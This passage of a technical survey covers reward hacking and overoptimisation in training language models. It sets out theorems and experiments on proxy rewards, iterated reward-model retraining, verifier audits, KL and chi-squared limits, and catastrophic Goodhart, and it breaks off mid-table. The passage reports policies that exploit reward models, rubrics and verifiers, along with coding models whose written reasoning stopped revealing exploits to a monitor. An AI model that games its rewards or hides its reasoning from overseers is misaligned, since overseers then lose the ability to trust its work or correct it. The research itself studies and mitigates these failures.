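*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theoretical case for updating. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, and true utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser maximises a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where $J < L$.

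Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources to the first two, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1, when the first two reach 7.07 and the others reach zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

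A floor of zero limits the loss here, but lowering the floor can make the loss arbitrarily large. Suppose utility is $s_1 + s_2$, the constraint is $e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} \le 2$, and the proxy counts only $s_1$. If both start at zero, the proxy can never gain more than 0.69. The optimiser keeps lowering $s_2$ to get closer to that limit, and by the time $s_2$ reaches −10, utility has fallen to −9.3.

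The main theorem gives general conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level u. The conditions are that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor and that, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. The second condition means, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. It holds, for example, when every attribute brings diminishing returns, under some further assumptions.

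The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all possible states with utility of at least u. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly frees resources to raise one that the proxy counts, so another possible state has a higher proxy score. An optimiser that keeps improving the proxy will therefore end up with utility below u. This theorem shows that training can leave utility lower than it was at the start, whereas Wang and Huang's finite-evaluation argument showed only that training falls short of an ideal.

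The designers can also replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, they choose the J attributes for which extra resources add the most utility, value those correctly, and treat the rest as constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in true utility. If the optimiser's speed is at most $\varepsilon$ and updates come every $\delta$ units of time, it can travel at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between updates. Utility keeps rising as long as that distance is short enough to stay within the region where the result holds, so designers can slow the optimiser or update more often. In the content example, revenue and engagement are the right attributes to reward at first, and the designers should stop when all four attributes reach 5.

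The guarantee requires an optimiser that lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so raises a rewarded one. If the optimiser could destroy an omitted attribute such as diversity for no gain, no interval between updates would be short enough for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee also requires the designers to know which attributes matter most at every update, whereas a developer has to estimate this from labels.

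### When repeated retraining settles

Retraining the reward model changes the policy, and the new policy changes the data for the next retraining. The theory of *performative prediction* studies this kind of feedback. A reward model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on responses from the policy trained against it leaves it unchanged. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions.

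Let $\varphi$ be the reward model's parameters and $D(\varphi)$ the distribution of data that results from optimising a policy against it. The theorem uses three constants:

- $\varepsilon$ is the most that $D(\varphi)$ can move when $\varphi$ changes by one unit.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the training loss changes with the data or the parameters.
- $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large $\gamma$ means that the data determine the parameters firmly.

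If $G(\varphi)$ is the reward model obtained by retraining on $D(\varphi)$, then

$$\|G(\varphi) - G(\varphi')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\varphi - \varphi'\|$$

When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two reward models to at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times its previous value. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable point by a standard fixed-point theorem, as *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) explains. If the ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance to that point at least a thousandfold.

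For example, suppose a reward model has one parameter $\theta$, the bonus it gives for writing in lists. A larger bonus leads to more lists, and labellers value lists less as they become common, so the average value of a list in the new labels is $1 - \varepsilon\theta$. Retraining with a squared-error loss, for which $\beta/\gamma$ is 1, sets the bonus to that average. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the bonus settles at about 0.67. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the bonus starts at zero, it alternates between 1 and 0 indefinitely. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, it swings further with each retraining.

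A stable reward model isn't necessarily a good one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a stable model may not have the lowest loss on the data that results from its use. The loss also measures only agreement with the labels, so a reward model that reproduces a labeller's mistake can still be stable.

Language-model training probably doesn't meet the conditions. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the optimised policy, so $\varepsilon$ is large or unbounded. With their KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001, raising one response's score by 0.001 multiplies its relative probability at the optimum by about 22,000. Neural networks also lack the required curvature, although *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without it under different assumptions about how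 the data change with the model.

### Four rounds in a controlled experiment

Since theory doesn't settle whether retraining works, Wolf and colleagues tested it directly. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models 70 million, with 160 million in some runs. A 7-billion-parameter gold model acted as the labeller. In each round, it compared two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, a new reward model trained on the results, and the policy took 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one configuration that had four. They varied three choices:

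| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the reward model | Latest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model to optimise | Latest; mean or minimum of all so far; average of their weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and minimum came close to the results from keeping all the data |
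| Starting policy for each round | Original; latest; a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights | Starting from the original was the most reliable |

In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances under all three ways of combining the data. This included runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, so the improvement didn't depend on a larger dataset. Labels on the current policy's responses helped more than the same number of labels on the original policy's responses.

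The case for keeping old data is less clear. By round four, reward models that kept all the data were trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and the researchers did not include a run that started with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having more data, which reduces overoptimisation even without retraining.

Most of the improvement came by the third round. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration. In each round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence, most rapidly in the first round.

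Policies that had already overoptimised were hard to fix. When each round started from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces, so improving the reward model has little effect once that variety is lost. Starting from blended weights gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs. A developer who retrains the reward model may therefore also need to return to an earlier policy.

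### Where the new information comes from

Human labels are expensive, so some methods try to do without them. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) optimises a policy against a reward model, then trains the reward model to prefer the new policy's responses to the old policy's, assuming that training has made the responses better. The method repeats both steps.

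The experiment used a policy and a reward model with 8 billion parameters each. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated training against a fixed reward model reached 47.2%. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 84.7% to 87.0%. This gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, so the artificial labels evidently contained some real information.

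The method's weakness is that if a policy raised its score through an exploit, the reward model would learn to prefer that exploit. Shi and colleagues select the best version of each policy and discard doubtful pairs, but both checks use the current reward model's scores, so they would miss responses that the model overrates. The policy's responses on AlpacaEval 2 grew about 15% longer, compared with 2% when the reward model stayed fixed. Given the length adjustment, this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a shared preference for length would produce this kind of drift. The researchers warn that the method may overoptimise if it runs without limit.

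A small amount of outside feedback can improve a reward substantially if it targets the reward's mistakes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a hand-written reward and learn a correction g to add to it. In each round, a labeller compares the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and training fits g to all the comparisons so far. If the original reward ranks a pair correctly, the loss keeps g close to zero. If it doesn't, the loss favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one.

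The method guarantees that if the optimised policy is the same in two successive rounds, it performs at least as well as the reference policy. By the second round, the data include comparisons between the two policies. If the reference policy were better, the repaired reward would rank it higher, and the optimiser would not have chosen the same policy again. The proof assumes error-free labels on every pair of behaviours the two policies can produce, a repaired reward that fits all of them, and perfect optimisation. It doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. A second result bounds the total loss during learning, but only for a variant with extra exploration, which the researchers did not test.

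The experiments used simulated labels on four tasks, including insulin dosing, traffic control and pandemic policy. The method matched or beat every alternative, and its final policies outperformed the reference policies. Continuing to optimise against the reward after repairs stopped did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually made insulin dosing worse because the policy could exploit the reward's remaining errors.

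Some outside information is necessary. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this for programs that check answers. Suppose a verifier accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. The training records would look the same if every accepted response were correct, so analyzing them cannot reveal the errors. No method that uses only these records can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses. Afrin and Shihab's result on shared errors in ensembles depends on the same ambiguity.

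Moya and colleagues break the ambiguity with audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is really correct. Their correction lowers the probability of the errors that audits have found, but first removes any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows. Probability taken from accepted errors then goes to correct responses. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the audits cover every error the policy produces and the correction stays strong enough, then

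$$q(t) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, $\kappa$ measures how effectively it can move the policy, and D is the maximum pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward. The initial errors fade, but continuing pressure can keep some errors in the policy. With D = 1 and $\lambda\kappa$ = 5, the bound approaches 5%.

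In their language-model experiment, a policy with half a billion parameters replaced the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Twenty rounds of ordinary training raised the verifier's acceptance rate to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. The share of correct answers was 97.2% with audits of every accepted answer and 95.2% with audits of a quarter of them. This was an easy case for audits because the labels were exact and a hint in every prompt pointed to the same exploit. Finding many rare exploits would take far more audits.

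### How quickly updates must arrive

The reward model stays fixed between updates, so the policy can exploit it like any other fixed reward model. The benefit of retraining therefore depends on how often the developer retrains it and how many labels each update uses.

Suppose an exploit appears in one response in 10,000, and training doubles its odds every 100 steps. At the start, a sample of 2,000 responses has only an 18% chance of containing it. After about 670 steps, the exploit appears in 1% of responses, so a sample of the same size would contain about 20 examples. After about 1,330 steps, it appears in half. The developer therefore has several hundred steps in which the exploit is common enough to find but still appears in fewer than half of responses. With a larger sample, the developer could find it sooner. Updates every 6,000 steps, as in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, would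 come too late.

Some researchers think a reward model doesn't have to be free of exploits, as long as each update arrives before the policy can make much use of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition on the optimiser's speed is a formal version of this view. It also explains why a reward model that would fail against an attacker trained only to break it might still be good enough for ordinary training.

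Recent work applies this view to *rubrics*, the lists of criteria that a language-model judge uses to assess responses. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses, which raised scores on three benchmarks by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. *EvoRubrics* (2026) argues that updating rubrics once per pass through the training data is too slow, so it trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy within each training step. Two methods from October 2026 also adapt the rubric to the policy. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) divides updates between the policy and the rubric-writing model according to how informative the rewards are. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) adjusts criteria after comparing responses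 written with and without the rubric.

Much of this work aims to keep rewards informative, but informative rewards can still be inaccurate. A criterion that distinguishes between two responses gives the policy a clear training signal even if it ranks them in the wrong order. Benchmark gains are also weak evidence about exploitation, because they don't show what would happen if optimisation continued.

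### The labeller as a slower fixed evaluator

If updates were instant and labels unlimited, the reward model would agree with the labeller on every response the policy produced, so the policy would in effect be training against the labeller. Retraining can correct mistakes the labeller recognises, but it also trains the reward model to repeat the labeller's own mistakes. As long as the labeller's standards stay the same, the labeller is a fixed evaluator, and the inevitability theorems apply.

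A fixed rubric has the same effect, even with an excellent judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained policy with its starting model. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). Judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward including particular statements. A better judge applies the criteria more reliably but can't make up for missing ones.

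Human labellers can notice a new trick, and developers can then change the labelling instructions. This is much slower than retraining a reward model, and it depends on somebody noticing. If people consistently prefer answers that sound confident, new labels will repeat that preference in every round.

A language model that supplies labels stays the same until the developer replaces it, and Wang and colleagues point out that the reward inherits its blind spots. For one of the reward models Bukharin and colleagues attacked, Llama 405B judged far fewer of the attacks successful than people did, so retraining on its labels would probably have left most of the errors the attacks exposed in place.

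An experiment can't measure the effect of labelling errors if the labeller also grades the results. Wolf and colleagues used the gold model for both, so its labels were correct by definition. The overoptimisation that remained after four rounds came from other causes, such as the delay between updates and the limited number of labels. Human labellers' errors would add to it.

### Whether retraining can entrench errors

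Wang and colleagues hypothesise, more pessimistically, that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often stabilise their shared blind spots instead of removing them. The two studies they cite give this hypothesis only limited support. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gap between proxy and gold rewards shrank over the rounds. In the other study, researchers trained coding models against a monitor that read their written reasoning. The models went on exploiting their tasks, but their reasoning no longer revealed it. This result shows that a policy can adapt to an evaluator, but not that retraining the evaluator makes a blind spot worse.

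Gauthier and colleagues describe a mechanism that could do so, which they call *alignment collapse*. They treat training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining. A policy optimised with that response in mind would maximise the current score plus a *steering term*, which measures how training on a response would change later rewards. In a simplified form, with U for the quality implied by the labels, the term is

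$$-\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_{\varphi}\, r(x,y)\|^2$$

The last factor measures how much one training step on the response changes its score. Overrated responses therefore lose reward before retraining would correct their scores. Ordinary reinforcement learning omits this term and treats the current reward model as permanent, so the policy is trained to exploit errors that the next update may or may not fix.

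Accurate labels should fix the reward model's errors. When they don't, the most likely reason is that the model is too small to represent true quality everywhere, so correcting one error may create another. In the researchers' small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true utility, and adding capacity substantially improved ordinary iterated training. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that larger reward models did better.

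Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 500 iterations, using a reward model in which only the final layer could change. On 817 questions, a language-model judge preferred the version with the steering term 440 times and the ordinary version 256 times, with 121 ties. But the steering version consulted the labeller when choosing which responses to train on, so it had information that the ordinary one lacked. When the researchers instead estimated the term from changes in the reward model's scores, the result was much closer, 242 to 201 with 374 ties. The term also does not protect against the labeller's mistakes, because it raises a response's reward whenever the labels overrate that response more than the reward model does.

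Retraining seems most likely to entrench the reward model's errors when the loop generates its own labels, as in Mutual-Taught, or when the policy no longer produces the better responses that would expose an error. This seems less likely when accurate labels come from outside the loop, the reward model is large enough to learn them, and each round starts from an earlier policy. Researchers could test this directly by running the loop for many rounds with one labeller and grading the policies with a different, more reliable one.

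## Limiting which policies the optimiser can reach

A developer can restrict the policy so that it can't reach outputs the reward model overrates, instead of retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues' open-set theorem rules out useful unhackable proxies when a policy's probabilities can vary freely. For finite sets of policies, however, they proved that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Suppose the only available policies are "always answer A", "always answer B" and "always answer C", with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A proxy that gives them 0, 1 and 1 doesn't distinguish B from C, but it never ranks a worse policy above a better one.

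The proof starts with the true reward and gradually turns it into its negative. By the end every ranking has reversed, so at some point a pair of policies must tie for the first time. No pair has reversed by then, so the changed reward is still unhackable, but because of the tie it is no longer equivalent to the true reward.

This argument fails if all the policies tie at once, because the reward is then trivial. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that this can happen, and that the theorem holds only if it includes a further condition, that the policies' *visit counts* don't all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are how often it takes each action in each situation. For a single prompt, they are the probabilities of each response. For example, three policies that answer B 0%, 50% and 100% of the time, and A otherwise, have visit counts on one line. All three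 tie if the reward for A equals the reward for B, and otherwise no two of them tie.

The theorem doesn't help a designer find a safe proxy, because the proof builds one by changing the true reward until two policies tie. Without ties in either reward, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy correctly, and a neural reward model rarely produces exact ties. The theorem does cover a language model stored in 16-bit numbers, since it can represent only finitely many policies. But with so many policies, a tiny change to the true reward produces the first tie, so the guaranteed proxy is nearly identical to the true reward. With ten policies, a designer could check all 45 pairs directly and wouldn't need a proxy.

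There is no matching guarantee for world models, which predict what will happen after each action. A world model is exploitable if one policy does better than another under the model but worse in reality. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one rewarded action, and an equal chance of starting in either. One policy always takes the rewarded action, a second does so only in the first state, and a third never does. Every world model ranks the policies in that order, whatever it predicts about movement between the states, so there is no non-equivalent pair of the kind the theorem guarantees for rewards. The proof for rewards doesn't apply to world models because it involves changing a reward into its negative, and probabilities can't be negative. Whether other conditions would give a guarantee is an open question.

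Limiting how far ahead a policy plans gives a weaker kind of safety. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the world model misplaces at most 1% of the probability of the next state. If the effective planning horizon is 11 steps or fewer, the model can't rate one policy more than one point above another that is actually more than one point better.

### How a KL penalty treats errors

Language-model developers more often limit the policy with a KL penalty. The optimal policy is then the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient that the first section called $\beta$. If the score is the gold reward $r^*$ plus an error $z$, the weight splits into two factors, $e^{r^*/\lambda}$ and $e^{z/\lambda}$. The first produces $\pi^*$, the policy that training on the gold reward would give. The second then reweights $\pi^*$ according to the errors. Monteiro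 Paes and colleagues use this to calculate exactly how much gold reward the errors cost. Rearranged, their result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] \;=\; -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{z/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{z/\lambda}]}\right)$$

The loss is large when the responses the reward model overrates are also the worse ones. The loss is also very sensitive to the penalty strength $\lambda$, because the error is divided by $\lambda$ inside an exponential.

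For example, suppose the starting policy gives an ordinary answer 89% of the time, a good one 10% and a padded one 1%. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so it overrates the padded answer by three points.

| | Starting policy | λ = 1 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on padding from the error | None | 20 times | 163,000 times |
| Share of padded answers | 1% | 6% | 82% |
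| Average quality, trained on the reward model | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.67 |
| Average quality, trained on true quality | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| KL divergence, trained on the reward model | 0 | 0.13 nats | 3.6 nats |

A strong penalty lets the policy improve slightly. A penalty a quarter as strong would let it improve much more if the reward model's scores were accurate, but here it leaves the policy far worse than when it started.

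Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a developer with a trusted score can forecast the change in gold reward before any training, using only samples from the starting policy. In their experiments, estimates of the gain in reward usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. They settled more slowly under weak penalties, where a few high-scoring responses dominate the result and exploitation is worst. A sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing an exploit that appears once in 10,000.

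### What a budget in nats allows

Best-of-n has no penalty coefficient, so n itself is the limit. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe each response by its percentile u among the scores of the starting policy's responses. The winner's percentile has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the KL formula from the first section:

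$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] \;=\; \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner. For n = 32 this is about 2.5 nats.

Best-of-32 sampling can make a response at most 32 times as likely as it was under the original policy, so an exploit that starts at one in 10,000 responses can reach at most 0.32%. A KL limit of 2.5 nats doesn't cap this ratio. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could stay within that limit and produce the exploit 34% of the time, if the relative probabilities of all other responses stayed the same. Both policies would have about the same KL divergence from the original, but the second would use the exploit about a hundred times as often.

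The methods also differ in how much reward they gain per nat of KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several with the theoretical maximum on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n came close to the maximum throughout, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the high end of the KL range. Three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short at every KL divergence tested. A KL measurement from one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe KL budget for another.

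### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy extremely close to its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this failure depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a score above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

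The construction moves a little probability to extreme scores. If the chance of scoring above t is $1/t^3$, one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising the total probability of those responses to 1% adds at least 10 points to the average score and about 0.15 nats to the KL divergence. A policy can get the same gain from scores above a million by raising their probability to one in 100,000, which adds only 0.0003 nats. If the chance fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, a gain of 10 points would add about 10 nats at any high threshold.

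These policies behave like the starting policy almost all the time, so their true quality hardly changes while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training may not find them, and they think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow.

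Light-tailed errors do less harm, provided they are independent of quality. The factor $e^{z/\lambda}$ then changes the distribution of errors but not that of quality. As long as the average of that factor is finite, the policy reaches the same true quality as it would with a perfect reward model at the same $\lambda$. Weakening the penalty keeps raising true quality, without limit if quality is unbounded. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of $e^{z/\lambda}$ is infinite at every $\lambda$, so no optimal policy exists.

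Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that average zero at every level of quality are not enough. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a quality between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle group, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push average quality above 1. (The researchers give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

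They also examined the scores of two open reward models of the time, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Starling's scores looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, as did the Pythia model's on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring token sequences raised Starling's score from an average of 0.33 to 2.24, but Llama was very unlikely to write the best sequence. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points. Both models therefore appeared light-tailed, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

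Later evidence is less reassuring but indirect. With the gibberish attacks described earlier, Zhang and colleagues showed that a stronger search can find far more extreme scores on a newer reward model. They didn't measure how likely a language model is to write such text, so their result doesn't settle whether the tail is heavy.

A developer can remove a heavy tail by capping the score. This is harmless if extreme scores carry no real information, but it would be a mistake for a stock-trading agent, because rare large gains and losses matter. Capping also doesn't fix errors that depend on quality. If the reward models used by Gao et al. resembled the two tested here, they were light-tailed, and gold reward still fell. Kwa et al. conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

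### Charging more for rare outputs

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly than Skalse and colleagues, whose definition needs only one pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a chosen *reference policy*, and they count hacking only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys as long as the cars drove like people. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps to speed up highway traffic, and journeys from the ramps became extremely long.

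This definition leads to a guarantee based on the *chi-squared divergence*, the average of $\pi/\pi_0 - 1$ over the new policy's outputs. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains in that policy's standard deviations. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proxy can be written as $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an uncorrelated remainder. Moving to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so subtracting $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$ from the proxy gain gives a lower bound on $\rho$ times the gain in true reward.

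For a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8 and normally distributed scores, best-of-4 has a proxy gain of 1.03 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.29, so the true gain is at least 0.44. For best-of-32, the proxy gain is 2.07, but the divergence is 15.3 and the bound falls below zero. Best-of-32 might still improve the output, but the correlation does not guarantee it. A developer needs trusted scores to estimate $\rho$.

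KL divergence averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_0$, whereas chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus one. An output that becomes 1,000 times as likely therefore counts as about 7 in KL and 999 in chi-squared. A policy with no more chi-squared divergence than best-of-32 can raise the probability of a one-in-10,000 exploit to at most 4%, compared with 34% if the limit is best-of-32's KL divergence.

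For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues limit how far a policy can move from a reference policy in the situations it reaches as well as in its individual actions. In an insulin-dosing simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but led to dangerous glucose levels. They prove that limiting actions alone generally can't guarantee any improvement in true reward. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the difference matters for agents that use tools over many steps.

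### A pessimistic version of best-of-n

In best-of-n, n controls both how much the system searches and how far it can go wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of a target policy by at most

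$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where C measures how rarely the starting policy produces the target policy's responses. The first term shrinks as a larger sample becomes more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make a badly scored response up to n times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by n. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow like $\sqrt n$.

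Their alternative samples from the policy that maximises the score minus $\beta$ times half the chi-squared divergence. It has three steps:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which $\max\{(r-c)/\beta,\,0\}$ averages 1 over the sample.
3. Draw new responses, accept each with a probability proportional to $\max\{(r-c)/\beta,\,0\}$, and return the first one accepted.

The pessimistic method gives each response a weight that rises linearly with its score, rather than exponentially. Drawing more samples brings the result closer to the intended policy without making that policy more extreme. For a fixed $\beta$ and a large enough n, increasing n further therefore never weakens the guarantee. On school mathematics problems, with several starting policies, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method kept its gains.

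The earlier example of ordinary, good and padded answers shows how much the type of limit can matter.

| Limit | Best setting | Average quality | Looser setting | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | λ ≈ 0.8 | 0.17 | λ = 0.25 | −0.67 |
| Best-of-n | n = 16 | 0.55 | n = 64 | 0.05 |
| Chi-squared penalty | β = 0.12 | 0.67 | β = 0.02 | −0.09 |

The KL penalty does badly because the padded answer scores so far above the good one, and it would do better with a smaller gap. All three methods fail if the limit is loose enough. The pessimistic method protects against drawing too many samples but not against setting $\beta$ too small, and the ideal $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and C, which a developer usually doesn't know.

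### Stopping at the turning point

If true reward rises and then falls as optimisation gets stronger, a developer could stop at the peak. According to a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues, true reward under best-of-n and similar methods can follow only four patterns: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise and then a fall, or a fall and then a rise. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, although it allows for steady improvement.

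As stated, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. In one counterexample, the bottom 90% of responses by proxy score are bad, the next 9.9% are good, nearly all of the top 0.1% are bad, and the top one in a million are good. The chance that best-of-n picks a good response is then about 10% at n = 1, 93% at n = 30, 1% at n = 10,000 and almost 100% at n = 10 million, so it changes direction twice. The winning answers to Gao and colleagues' riddle also went from good to bad and back to good as n grew. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion still holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which may describe averages over many prompts reasonably well.

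Their method, HedgeTune, looks for the peak. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which a further increase would no longer raise true reward:

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

In the padding example, this gives n between 16 and 17. The method also works for two variants of best-of-n. One chooses among the n responses at random, favouring high scores, and the other draws n from a Poisson distribution. The Poisson version comes within 0.007 nats of the optimal KL-penalised policy if scores are evenly spread, so a developer can try different penalties without training a new policy for each.

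In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of scores. From about n = 50, choosing less greedily among the samples raised true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n. They also trained 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on labels from a gold model, much as Coste and colleagues had. HedgeTune found settings near the peak in cases where quality rose and then fell. If the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was to keep the starting policy.

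HedgeTune requires true scores to choose n. The right n depends on the quality of roughly the top 1/n of responses, so a calibration set for n = 1,000 must contain many thousands of responses to include enough of them. Stopping at the peak also leaves the reward model's errors in place, so the gain is limited to what the policy can reach before those errors start to lower the true score.

### Improvements that a limit blocks

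Every limit of this kind measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. If the starting policy writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, making it write that proof every time takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, the same amount as making it always produce an exploit that was equally rare.

Huang and colleagues prove that no selection method that uses only the reward model's scores and the starting policy's probabilities can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however many responses it samples. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, this bound is 0.025 if the starting policy gives the ideal response once in 100 attempts. It rises to 0.25, a large loss on a scale from 0 to 1, if the policy gives that response once in 10,000 attempts.

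Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments show the drawback in practice. The table gives median true reward over five random seeds (higher is better). The "Helpful answers" experiment used language models, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward.

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | KL limit on actions | Chi-squared limit on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
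| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
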